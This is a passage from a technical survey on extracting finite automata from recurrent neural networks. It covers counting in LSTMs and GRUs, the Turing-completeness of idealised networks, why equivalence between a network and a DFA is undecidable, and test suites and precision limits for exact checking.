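| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All of these networks had learned their training strings. Networks 2, 3 and 7 still seemed non-regular after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Network 4 changed between epochs 371 and 372, although its weights moved a distance of only 0.004. Before the change, the finer grid gave an automaton of 2,564 states. Afterward, the splitting stopped in three steps at the same four-state DFA that Tomita had found.

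Blair and Pollack call these computations strong evidence, not a formal proof. Growth in the number of states between two grids could still level off on a finer grid. A coarse grid can also give a misleading count, as with Network 5, whose automaton shrank from 21 states to 7 when the grid became finer.

Their results also weaken the argument that a network which fits its data has probably learned the smallest DFA that fits. They conclude that networks like these can learn a non-regular language more easily than the smallest regular one. However, Tomita's training sets are sparse, and Blair and Pollack suggest that more comprehensive ones might keep networks away from such solutions. Weiss and colleagues later extracted all seven intended grammars from GRU networks, which would be consistent with that suggestion.

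### Which architectures can count

A counter needs a hidden value that can keep growing. In the same year as their extraction method, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the standard designs on this point. An LSTM has a memory cell c, which it updates as

c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · c̃

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and the new content c̃ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates fully open, the cell adds 1 or subtracts 1 at each step, just as the counting network does. The GRU's update is

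h(t) = z · h(t−1) + (1 − z) · h̃

This is a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1, so the result stays in that range. An Elman network with the usual tanh function also keeps every value in that range. Either design could count in very small steps, but only until the steps no longer fit. Weiss and colleagues expect such a network to learn to count about as far as its training strings require.

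An Elman network can count if it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU unit can't store a negative total, so the network needs one unit to count the a's, another to count the b's, and a classifier that compares the two counts. Weiss and colleagues say that ReLU networks are notoriously hard to train.

They then trained LSTM and GRU networks with 10 hidden units on a^n b^n, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, after which it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^(n+1). The GRU wrongly accepted a^n b^(n+1) from n = 39 onwards, well within its training range. On 1,000 test strings close to the boundary of the language, with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. For a^n b^n c^n, with n up to 50 in training and up to about 150 in the test, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

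The LSTM failed on long strings because its gates were not fully open, so small errors built up. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. If such a counter accepts when it is within 1/2 of zero, it rejects a^100 b^100, which leaves it at 1, but accepts a^100 b^101, which leaves it at 0.02. This resembles the error they observed.

Because of the drift, the network has learned a different language from the intended one, but no DFA recognizes this language either. In exact arithmetic, after a^i this counter accepts only if the number of b's that follow is close to 1.01 times i, so prefixes with widely different i still need different states.

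"Can count" and "can't count" describe what a network does in practice. Blair and Pollack's networks use tanh, and in exact arithmetic their languages may well be non-regular even though the networks have no usable counter. At fixed precision, the LSTM can count only up to a limit, as noted on a Technion web page about the 2018 comparison.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recommend their method mainly for simple recurrent networks and GRUs. They warn that it may produce only a finite-state approximation of an LSTM's more complex behaviour. For LSTMs, they suggest extracting a counter automaton, which is a finite automaton with counters attached, but they leave this to future work.

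Later papers confirm that recurrent networks can count exactly. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports hand-built networks that solve a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and balanced parentheses perfectly. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) constructs a recurrent network that simulates a counter machine. The network stores each counter as a pair of numbers, much like the two ReLU units. The counters can grow in proportion to the length of the string, so the construction lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the length. A string of a million symbols needs about 20 bits per counter.

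State-space models and other linear recurrent networks have a different weakness if their transitions have only nonnegative eigenvalues. They can't count modulo any number, according to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), which cites three earlier papers. An eigenvalue is a factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the hidden vector in some direction. To track parity over a run of 1s, a network must alternate between two conditions. Repeated multiplication by −1 produces that alternation, but multiplication by nonnegative factors never does. The counting network is a linear recurrence with a factor of 1, so an architecture that can express a language with no DFA may be unable to express one whose DFA has two states.

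In *Tasklets*, the broadest recent comparison, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 24 architectures on 16 synthetic tasks. Most architectures learned to recognise a^n b^n c^n and balanced brackets. Nearly all struggled with a counting task, in which the model reads 124 symbols and then states how often each of four symbols occurred. This is harder than answering yes or no, because the model has to keep several counts at once and report the exact numbers.

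Neither result is direct evidence about unbounded counting, because the strings have at most about 128 symbols. Within that limit, only 42 non-empty strings have the form a^n b^n c^n, and the training set has 100,000 examples, so a model could memorise all 42, and so could a DFA.

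## Can an exact check be made from the weights?

Running a network on strings can show only that it agrees with a DFA on those strings. The weights specify the whole update rule, which for the counting network was enough to prove something about infinitely many strings at once. Could a program take the weights of any RNN-acceptor and the table of any DFA, and always report correctly whether the two accept the same language?

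No program can make an exact check from the weights for idealised networks, which have rational weights and calculate without rounding. These networks can carry out any computation a computer can, so predicting their answers on all strings is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will eventually do.

### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, like a DFA, but it also has an unlimited tape that it can read and write. Turing machines can compute anything a computer program can.

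A network has to fit the whole tape into a fixed number of hidden values. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape in two at the machine's current position. Each half then works as a stack, where only the top symbol is accessible. To move along the tape, the machine pops a symbol off one stack and pushes it onto the other.

Each stack of 0s and 1s becomes a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the top of the stack comes first. An empty stack has q = 0. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 has q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

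The units apply a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0, and turns numbers above 1 into 1. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, list the stack operations:

- read the top symbol: top = σ(4q − 2);
- push 0: q/4 + 1/4;
- push 1: q/4 + 3/4;
- pop: 4q − 2·top − 1;
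- test whether the stack is empty: σ(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

For q = 13/16, 4q − 2 is 5/4, which σ caps at 1, so the top symbol is 1. Popping it gives 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, which encodes a stack holding a single 0. Popping again gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which encodes the empty stack.

Base 4 leaves a gap between the two cases the network must distinguish. If the top symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4, however many symbols lie underneath. In ordinary binary, a 0 followed by many 1s would be almost the same number as a 1 followed by 0s, so the formula for the top symbol would fail.

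### From two stacks to a halting unit

Units with values of 0 or 1 store the Turing machine's state, much as threshold units did in the switch machine. The state determines what happens to each stack. The network computes all four possible results for each stack (no change, push 0, push 1, pop), sets the three it doesn't need to 0, and adds the four together. Siegelmann and Sontag do this without multiplying a stack value q by a 0-or-1 signal r. They use σ(q + r − 1), which is q when r is 1 and 0 when r is 0. The network takes four updates to simulate one step of the Turing machine.

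One unit, the halting unit, stays at 0 while the machine is running and switches to 1 when it halts.

Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data. The program can be encoded as a single number in the initial hidden vector, so the weights can be the same for every program.

The construction also works with ReLU units, which are more common in practice. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, replace each σ unit with two ReLU units, using the identity σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Their halting signal, the difference between two such units, is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at every other step.

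### Why no algorithm can compare every network with every DFA

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it halts. Suppose that a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. If P would halt, D runs forever; otherwise, D halts. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

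The result for RNN-acceptors follows from the halting unit. The argument below is derived from the construction, but Siegelmann and Sontag state a similar result, that no algorithm can determine whether a given unit ever takes the value 0.

Take any Turing machine M and a network that simulates it. Let the alphabet contain only the symbol a, and let each a advance the simulation by one update. Reading the string a^n then runs the simulation for n updates. Let the classifier accept when the halting signal is 1.

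- If M never halts, the network rejects every string, so it is exactly equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything.
- If M halts after T updates, the network accepts a^T, so it is not equivalent to that DFA.

A program that could compare any network with any DFA could compare this network with the one-state DFA and so determine whether M halts. No program can determine this for every M, so no program can compare every network with every DFA.

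Every network in this family has an exact DFA, unlike the counting network. With Chen and colleagues' halting signal, the network's language is either empty, in which case the minimal DFA has one state, or contains only the string a^T, in which case it has T + 2 states. So even if the network's language is guaranteed to be regular, no algorithm can always find the right DFA.

Such an algorithm would have to be able to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and which nobody has proved or refuted. A Turing machine can go through these even numbers in order and halt at the first one that is not such a sum. One could write down the weights of a network that simulates this machine. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if that network is equivalent to the DFA that rejects every string.

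The undecidability depends on the kind of unit. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that their question about a unit's values is decidable for networks made only of threshold units, because these have finitely many states. The switch machine is such a network, so someone with its weights could check it exactly. Siegelmann and Sontag expect the question to be decidable for purely linear units as well. They find it remarkable that the question is so much harder for σ, which is partly linear and partly a threshold, than for either kind of unit alone.

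### The same argument for language models

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved the corresponding theorem for networks that act as language models. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities the network gives to each symbol and to the end of the string.

The proof compares the network with a single-state probabilistic automaton. At each step the automaton produces another a with probability 1/2 and stops with probability 1/2, so the string a^n has weight 1/2^(n+1). The network simulates a Turing machine as before. While the halting unit is off, "another a" and "stop" receive equal scores, so each has probability 1/2 and the network matches the automaton. When the halting unit switches on, the score for a rises by 1, and the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton if and only if the machine never halts.

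It follows that no algorithm can compute the distance between an arbitrary network and an arbitrary automaton, under any measure of distance. Any such measure is zero exactly when the two are equal, so computing it would solve the halting problem.

Chen and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can determine whether two networks give every string the same weight. Their proof compares a simulating network with a trivial network that gives a^n the weight 1/2^(n+1), as does the one-state automaton. They also show that no algorithm can find the smallest number of hidden units needed to reproduce a given network's weights for all strings. A network whose output probabilities are always 1/2 and 1/2 needs no hidden units, so finding the minimum would again solve the halting problem.

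A language model can be used to accept or reject strings by accepting those whose weight is at least some threshold c. The accepted strings form the model's cut-point language. Marzouk and de la Higuera end by asking whether an algorithm can decide if a cut-point language equals the language of a given DFA.

Chen and colleagues' work seems to imply that no exact check is possible for general ReLU models. They construct a network that gives every string a weight below 0.12 if a given Turing machine never halts, and gives some string a weight of at least 0.25 if it does. With a threshold of 0.2, the cut-point language is empty exactly when the machine never halts. It is therefore undecidable whether this language equals that of the DFA that rejects every string. This conclusion is derived from their theorem and leaves the question open for narrower classes of model.

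### Finding a difference and proving sameness

Running a network and a DFA on all strings in order of length will eventually find a disagreement if there is one, but the search never stops if they are equivalent.

Every sound method of proving equivalence must fail on some network that is equivalent to its DFA. Suppose instead that some method eventually confirmed every true equivalence and never confirmed a false one. We could alternate between running it and searching for a disagreement. One of the two would always stop, so together they would decide equivalence, which is impossible.

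A program also cannot calculate from the weights how long the search must run. If it could, we could search up to that length and know the answer. Chen and colleagues prove a related result using the "busy beaver" numbers, which give the most steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting. These numbers grow faster than any function that a program can compute. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the number for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870. A network that simulated the five-state machine that runs for this many steps would reject every string of fewer than 47 million symbols but accept a longer one.

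### Other activation functions and architectures

Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is also undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. Kilian and Siegelmann (1993) had already largely answered this for RNN-acceptors in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks*, where they proved that networks with the activation function 2/(1 + e^−x) − 1 can also simulate any Turing machine. This function equals tanh(x/2), so halving all the weights extends the result to tanh networks.

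Smooth units never reach exactly 0 or 1, so small errors would normally accumulate and corrupt the stored information. Kilian and Siegelmann avoid this by storing information in the timing of simulated alarm clocks. Between alarms, the control units are idle and their values settle back towards fixed points. Their simulation may take exponentially longer than the machine it simulates.

A classifier with a threshold can still detect whether the halting unit is close to 1, so the argument about accepting and rejecting should still apply. The argument about language models needs probabilities of exactly 1/2, so it does not carry over directly.

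Second-order networks, the kind used in the early extraction experiments, have the same power in principle. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) proves that m + 2n + 1 units of unlimited precision can simulate a Turing machine with m symbols and n states.

The evidence for GRUs is weaker. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* aims to show that GRUs with unlimited precision match pushdown automata, which have finitely many states and one stack. The gates make this difficult because popping a stack means multiplying by a number greater than 1, and a gate can only multiply by a number between 0 and 1. Even if the construction succeeds, one stack is not enough to simulate a Turing machine. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence of deterministic pushdown automata is decidable.

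Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every state-space model whether it accepts at least one string. This is the same as deciding whether the model differs from the DFA that rejects every string.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, which has a finite list of states and two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Minsky machines are as powerful as Turing machines. The input string lists the steps of a supposed run of the machine. One layer of the model keeps the two counters by adding and subtracting, as the counting network does, and the rest of the model checks that every step is legal. The model accepts a string exactly when it describes a complete run that ends in the machine's final state.

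This construction needs far less precision than storing a stack in a single number. The number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of the length, as in the earlier network that simulates a counter machine, and Alsmann and Lange prove that the question remains undecidable under that restriction. They do not treat LSTMs, but the same argument probably applies to an idealised LSTM with fully open gates, since LSTMs can also count.

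### Checking only up to a fixed length

One can decide whether the two machines agree on all strings of at most m symbols by running both on every such string. But this can take far too long, and reading the weights doesn't provide a general shortcut.

Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that for ReLU language models, checking agreement up to length m is EXP-hard. The check is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, and some of those problems provably have no fast solution. The proof reuses the earlier network and one-state automaton, which agree up to length m exactly when the Turing machine does not halt within m steps.

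The result depends on writing m in binary. A value of m with 100 binary digits fits on one short line, but the simulation may have to run for about 10^30 steps. There is only one string of each length over {a}, so the difficulty here comes from the length of the computation, not the number of strings.

With a larger alphabet, the number of strings makes an exact check difficult even when m is small. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton give any string up to a given length weights that differ by more than a threshold.

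The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables or their negations and requires at least one of them to be true. A string of n bits represents one setting of the variables. The automaton in effect picks a condition at random and reads the string to check whether it holds. The network gives the same weight to all strings of the same length. On strings of n bits, the difference between the automaton's weight and the network's is proportional to the number of conditions that hold, so it reaches a certain size only if some setting satisfies them all.

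The network in this proof does not use its memory, and each of its hidden values and weights fits in two bits. Marzouk and de la Higuera therefore conclude that the result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. However, the hardness in this proof comes entirely from the probabilistic automaton, which follows many paths for a single string. Since a DFA follows only one, the theorem does not directly cover comparing an RNN-acceptor with a DFA.

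Alsmann and Lange studied that case. The table gives their results for state-space models whose update multiplies each hidden value by its own factor, which may depend on the input.

| Restriction | Does the model accept any string? |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| at most m symbols, m written in unary | NP-complete |
| at most m symbols, m written in binary | PSPACE-hard; solvable in nondeterministic exponential time |
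| constant number of bits | PSPACE-complete |

Writing m in unary means using m marks, so the problem's description is as long as the strings themselves. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. Most researchers believe that neither NP-complete nor PSPACE-complete problems have fast general solutions, but nobody has proved it.

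### Language models whose weights add up to one

Approximate comparison is decidable for consistent language models, those in which the weights of all finite strings add up to 1. In an inconsistent model, some of the probability goes to strings that never end.

Marzouk and de la Higuera show how to decide whether a consistent network and a consistent probabilistic automaton give any string weights that differ by more than a tolerance c. The algorithm goes through the strings one by one, comparing the two weights and keeping a running total for each model. It stops if it finds a difference greater than c. Otherwise it continues until both totals have reached 1 − c. Every remaining string then has a weight of at most c in both models, so no remaining difference can exceed c. The algorithm works for any computable activation function.

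With a tolerance of 1/1,000, the one-state automaton's total passes 0.999 after ten strings, from ε to a^9. The algorithm may need many more strings to bring the network's total past 0.999, and no formula gives that number in advance.

Exact equality remains undecidable even for consistent models. In Marzouk and de la Higuera's construction, the probability of stopping is always at least 1/3, so the network is consistent whether or not the Turing machine halts. This is an inference from their proof. Repeating the algorithm with smaller tolerances can narrow down the largest difference to any precision, but no tolerance above zero can show that the difference is exactly zero. A disagreement can go undetected on strings of very low weight, as it can with an error bound under a distribution.

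It may also be hard to know whether a model is consistent. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine this for every ReLU network, and that training does not guarantee it. In their example, a two-layer network is trained on the single string a. It starts with weights that gradient descent leaves unchanged, yet it is inconsistent because it assigns some probability to a string of a's that never ends.

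### What follows for a trained network

These are all worst-case results, and their proofs use networks constructed for the purpose. They rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every network. A particular trained network may still be checkable, just as programmers can prove that a particular program halts even though the halting problem is undecidable in general. For example, the parity network with one hidden number is easy to check because that number can reach only two values.

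*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) gives three reasons why Siegelmann and Sontag's construction is unlike ordinary deep learning. The construction allows the network unlimited steps, it needs unlimited precision, and gradient-based training seems unlikely to find it. Weiss and colleagues also make the first two points.

The objection about time is weak here because, in the derivation above, the network reads one symbol of the string at each update and gives its output as soon as the string ends. The derivation only needs long strings, and exact equivalence covers strings of every length.

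The objection about precision is much stronger. Each symbol on a stack takes two bits, and an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can hold a stack of about 12 symbols. Kilian and Siegelmann call their construction "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding. They also show that no fixed number of bits is enough to reproduce the behaviour of every idealised sigmoid network. A network on a real computer has a fixed number of bits, so an exact check is possible in principle, though it may take unreasonably long.

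Whether training ever produces networks that are hard to check is an empirical question. It can apparently produce complicated ones, since the splitting of hidden vectors in Blair and Pollack's small trained networks often seemed endless. But a network can be complicated without simulating a Turing machine, and nobody seems to have reported a trained acceptor that simulates one.

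## What bound on length or on states makes exact extraction possible?

A tester can extract a DFA and prove it exact given either a length m beyond which strings don't matter or a limit N on the number of states in the network's minimal DFA. Either limit leaves only finitely many strings to test. The proof covers only strings of length at most m under the first limit, but strings of every length under the second.

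### When only short strings matter

Every finite language is regular. For any length bound m, a prefix-tree automaton can accept exactly the strings of at most m symbols that the network accepts. It has one state for each string of at most m symbols, plus a rejecting state for all longer strings. The state for a string u accepts if the network accepts u, and on symbol a it leads to the state for ua, or to the rejecting state if ua has more than m symbols. Giles and colleagues relied on the regularity of finite languages in 1991. Their extraction procedure assumed only that the hidden grammar could have a regular representation, which they noted is always true when its strings have bounded length, as in a training sample.

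For a binary alphabet, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes, which is 2,047 for m = 10 and about two million for m = 20. For an alphabet of k symbols, it has (k^(m+1) − 1)/(k − 1) nodes.

The tree reproduces the network's outputs, including its mistakes. Giles and colleagues checked their networks on 65,535 strings, which are exactly the nodes of the tree for m = 15. A tree filled in from a network's outputs would agree with the network on all of these strings, including those where Giles and colleagues' ten-state DFA disagrees with it.

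But the tree explains very little. Building it requires running the network on every string in it, so it never predicts an answer the tester hasn't already seen. Each of its states stands for a single string, whereas state E of the parity automaton stands for a property that infinitely many strings share.

Minimising the tree helps only partly. For parity up to length 10, Hopcroft's algorithm reduces the 2,048 states (the tree plus the extra rejecting state) to 21. These 21 states still track length, because the automaton must reject every string longer than 10. The two-state parity automaton gives the same answers up to length 10 without tracking length. The tester chose the cut-off, so the automaton's behaviour beyond it is not evidence about the network.

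### When the number of states has a known limit

Suppose a hypothesis DFA has n states and the network's minimal DFA has at most N. If the two are not equivalent, they disagree on some string of at most n + N − 2 symbols, so agreement on every string up to that length proves exact equivalence. Karp's bound on automaticity relies on this fact.

Combining the two transition tables gives one table with at most n + N states and two initial states. For each length i, two states belong to the same group if no string of at most i symbols leads one to accept and the other to reject. At i = 0, the accepting states form one group and the rejecting states the other. At each later step, two states stay together only if they were together in the previous step and every symbol takes them to states that were also together in that step.

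Groups can split as i grows, but they never merge. If a step splits no group, no later step will either, because the next step applies the same rule to the same groups. The sorting starts with two groups (if every state accepts, or every state rejects, the two machines are equivalent) and can't end with more than n + N, so at most n + N − 2 steps can split a group. If some string separates two states, including the two initial states, they must be in different groups after n + N − 2 steps.

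The tester can't see the network's DFA, but the proof needs only the limit on its size.

A small example uses two machines that read strings over the single symbol a. The first counts modulo 2, with states E and O. It starts in E and accepts in E. The second counts modulo 3, with states 0, 1 and 2. It starts in 0 and accepts in 0 and 2.

| Length of string allowed | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {E, 0, 2}, {O, 1} |
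| up to 1 | {E, 0}, {2}, {O, 1} |
| up to 2 | {E, 0}, {2}, {O}, {1} |
| up to 3 | {E}, {0}, {2}, {O}, {1} |

Started in E and 0, the machines agree on ε, a and aa, but the first rejects aaa and the second accepts it. Since 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, this pair reaches the limit, and no smaller formula would hold for every pair.

The limit can also be much higher than the length of the shortest string that distinguishes two automata. For the parity automaton and the 104-state table of the machine that switches after 50 symbols, the limit is 2 + 104 − 2 = 104, but the shortest such string has 51 symbols. There are about 4 × 10^31 binary strings of up to 104 symbols, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 10^18 years.

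Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, use the same joined table to bound the length of the longest string on which two DFAs differ, instead of the shortest. If two DFAs, each with at most s states, differ on only finitely many strings, those strings have at most 2s − 2 symbols. So when the state limit is known, one disagreement on a longer string proves that there are infinitely many.

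### From checking a DFA to learning one

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) find that a learner needs labelled strings of length up to 2n − 2 to get a language with an n-state target right at every length. This is the n + N − 2 limit with N = n.

Like Gold's learner, this one proposes the smallest DFA that fits the labels. The target has n states and also fits them, so the proposal never has more than n states. If both machines fit the labels of all strings up to length 2n − 2, they agree on every string.

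The proof also shows how to construct the DFA from the labels. A prefix of at most n − 1 symbols reaches any state, one more symbol follows any transition out of it, and an extension of at most n − 2 symbols distinguishes any two states. Labels for all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are therefore enough. For parity, n is 2, so the sufficient length is two symbols. There are seven strings of at most that length, and Gold's learner settled on the parity automaton after seeing them. For the 103-state switch machine, the sufficient length is 204.

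A learner that has reached the right DFA still can't safely announce it without knowing a limit on the number of states. Chen, Ma and Li prove that a learner with no such limit can safely announce an answer only if the labels up to some length rule out every other language in the class. Even the class of all finite languages fails this condition. A learner that knows a limit of N states can wait for the labels up to length 2N − 2, announce the smallest DFA that fits, and be certain it is correct. A state limit therefore makes finite identification possible, though no learner can achieve it for all regular languages.

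They also prove that a program can calculate a sufficient length from the target's complexity exactly when some algorithm can decide equivalence for the class. DFAs meet this condition. Context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets, do not, so no program can calculate a sufficient length for them, although one exists for grammars of each size.

The same is true of the idealised networks that simulate Turing machines, and no program can calculate N from their weights. In the halting construction, the minimal DFA has T + 2 states if the Turing machine halts after T updates. A value for N would therefore bound T, which would settle whether the machine halts.

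Testing can't establish N either, since a sample gives only a lower bound on the number of states a DFA needs. The size of the DFA that labelled the training data also isn't a safe value for N. Some of the LSTM networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on five-state DFAs had provably learned languages that need more than five states, so assuming N = 5 for them would have been wrong.

### Test suites that use a state limit

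Testing every string up to length n + N − 2 is wasteful, because many of the strings check the same thing. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described a smaller set of strings that is still sufficient. Engineers call such a set a conformance test suite, and use it to check whether a device or program behaves as its finite-state design requires. Each test string has three parts:

- a prefix that leads the hypothesis into one of its states, with or without one further symbol;
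- a middle of up to N − n arbitrary symbols;
- an ending from a fixed set of strings that tells every pair of the hypothesis's states apart.

Suppose the network passes every test. The prefixes that reach the n states of the hypothesis must reach n different states of the network's DFA, because the endings produce different answers from each one. At most N − n states remain. Allowing the middle to be one symbol longer reaches at least one new state until none are left, so the prefixes and middles together reach every state. Adding the further symbol then covers every transition, and the endings check where each one leads.

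For the parity automaton, the prefixes ε and 1 reach the two states, and the empty ending distinguishes them. If N is 2, the suite consists of ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11, which are five of the seven strings of length at most 2. If N is 103, the suite has about 1.5 × 10^31 strings, which is little better than testing all 2 × 10^31 strings of length at most 103.

The suite is far more useful to a tester who has already found the 103-state DFA and knows that N is 103. The strings then need no middle. There are 207 prefixes and at most 102 endings, so 21,114 strings are enough to prove that the network exactly matches the hypothesis. An ordinary computer can run these in moments. If the tester can only say that N is 113, the middle may have up to ten symbols, and there may be as many as 43 million strings.

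The test suite therefore grows exponentially with N − n, the number of states the network might have beyond those in the hypothesis. With a binary alphabet, each additional state roughly doubles the size of the suite.

### A single secret string

Choosing strings more cleverly can't, in general, avoid an exponential number of membership queries. *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (Angluin, 1981) established a lower bound on that number. A DFA that accepts only one secret string shows how the bound arises. If the secret has 30 binary symbols, the DFA has 32 states, one for each number of correct symbols from 0 to 30 and one for any string that isn't a prefix of the secret.

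There are 2^30 possible secrets, or about 10^9. Every query before the right one gets the answer "reject" and eliminates at most one candidate. A tester who knows that N is 32, and even that the language contains exactly one string, may still need more than a billion queries. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all "reject".

A computer that tries a million strings a second would try all billion strings in 18 minutes. With a secret of 60 symbols, the DFA has only 62 states, but the same computer would need about 36,500 years.

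A network of 31 threshold units can implement the 32-state DFA. The units form a chain, e0 to e30. Only e0 is on at the start, and it turns off after the first symbol. Each later unit turns on if the unit before it was on and the new symbol matches the secret at that position. The network accepts if e30 is on at the end of the string.

Anyone with the weights can read the secret directly, because the sign of the weight from the input to each unit gives one symbol. The billion queries are needed only by someone who can see nothing but the network's answers. The hardness results show that access to the weights can't avoid this much work for every network.

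Trained networks can also fail on special strings that random testing rarely finds. *Differentiable Exact Learning* describes the Neural GPU, a network that learned binary arithmetic from examples. It was accurate on random inputs 100 times longer than those in training, but later tests found failures on symmetric inputs and on sums with long carries. Random numbers seldom produce a carry that runs through many digits, so the paper's own tests add pairs of numbers in which a single digit repeats throughout.

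### Learning from accepted strings only

A state limit also removes Gold's obstacle to learning regular languages from a text, which lists only the strings in the language. Only finitely many DFAs have at most s states, and Angluin proved in 1980 that any finite collection of languages can be learned from a text. The learner orders the DFAs so that each language comes before any larger language that contains it, then proposes the first DFA that accepts every string seen so far.

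This takes a lot of time and memory. With ten states and two symbols, there are about 10^23 tables to consider. The learner must also store the short strings it has seen, because a string that rules out a wrong DFA may appear only once. Flammarion and colleagues show that storing strings of up to 2s − 2 symbols is enough, but the number of these strings grows exponentially with s.

They also prove that exact learning over an alphabet of two or more symbols always needs exponential memory. With polynomial memory, a learner must sometimes settle on a DFA that is wrong on exponentially many strings. Their own polynomial-memory algorithm eventually makes errors only on strings of at most 2s − 2 symbols.

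A tester who can rerun the network does not need to store its past answers. The result matters more for methods that learn from recorded runs, where a string may appear only once.

### Finite precision gives a limit, but a useless one

Every deployed recurrent network is already a finite automaton, because real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. If a network has d hidden values of b bits each, its hidden vector is one of at most 2^(bd) bit patterns. Each symbol turns one pattern into another, and the classifier accepts or rejects each pattern, so the patterns are the states of a DFA that matches the network exactly.

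The argument holds only if the hidden values are all that the network carries from one symbol to the next, and if the same hidden values and symbol always give the same result. For an LSTM, the hidden values must include the memory cells. The second condition can fail on some graphics processors, because they add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which can change the rounding.

The argument does not extend to a network that can write to an external memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* trains small recurrent controllers that move over a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The grid grows as needed, so the controller and grid together can carry out any computation, even when the controller alone has finitely many states. The training runs for the paper's universal Turing-machine task came from a controller with only 15 states.

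Every network that meets the two conditions has at most N = 2^(bd) states. For eight units of 16 bits, N is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. To prove such a network equivalent to the two-state parity automaton, a tester would have to check all strings of up to 2 + 2^128 − 2 = 2^128 symbols. At a billion symbols a second, reading a single string of that length would take about 10^22 years. For a GRU with 50 hidden units of 32 bits, like the smallest in Weiss and colleagues' experiments, N has 482 digits.

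This limit is usually far above the true number of states. The 53-unit network for the switch machine stores one bit per unit, so N = 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, but its minimal DFA has 103 states.

No sharper theorem based on the number of bits alone could make the test length practical. With 62 digits instead of 23, the binary-counter version of the switch machine has 127 one-bit units. It agrees with the parity automaton on every string of fewer than 2^62 symbols (about 4.6 × 10^18) and gives the opposite answer on every longer string. A test length that is safe for every network with 127 bits of memory must therefore be at least 2^62. A useful value of N must depend on something more specific, such as which hidden vectors a particular network can reach.

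### What rounding does to two small networks

No DFA matches the network that counts a's and b's if it uses exact arithmetic. An exact DFA does exist once the network's hidden value is stored in a fixed number of bits, and the storage format determines which DFA.

A standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so the result of adding 1 to 16,777,216 is rounded back to 16,777,216. The count then stays there however many more a's follow, and a falling count sticks at −16,777,216 in the same way. A 16-bit integer typically wraps round instead, so 65,536 a's bring the count back to 0.

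| Format of the hidden number | Behaviour at the limit | States in the minimal DFA | Length of the shortest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit integer | wraps round | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 16-bit floating point, 8 significant bits | stops at ±256 | 513 | 513 |
| 16-bit floating point, 11 significant bits | stops at ±2,048 | 4,097 | 4,097 |
| 32-bit floating point, 24 significant bits | stops at ±16,777,216 | 33,554,433 | 33,554,433 |

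An error here is a string on which the rounded network differs from the ideal one. In the 32-bit case, the shortest errors include 16,777,217 a's followed by 16,777,216 b's. The network's count does not increase at the last a, so the b's return it to 0 and the network accepts the string.

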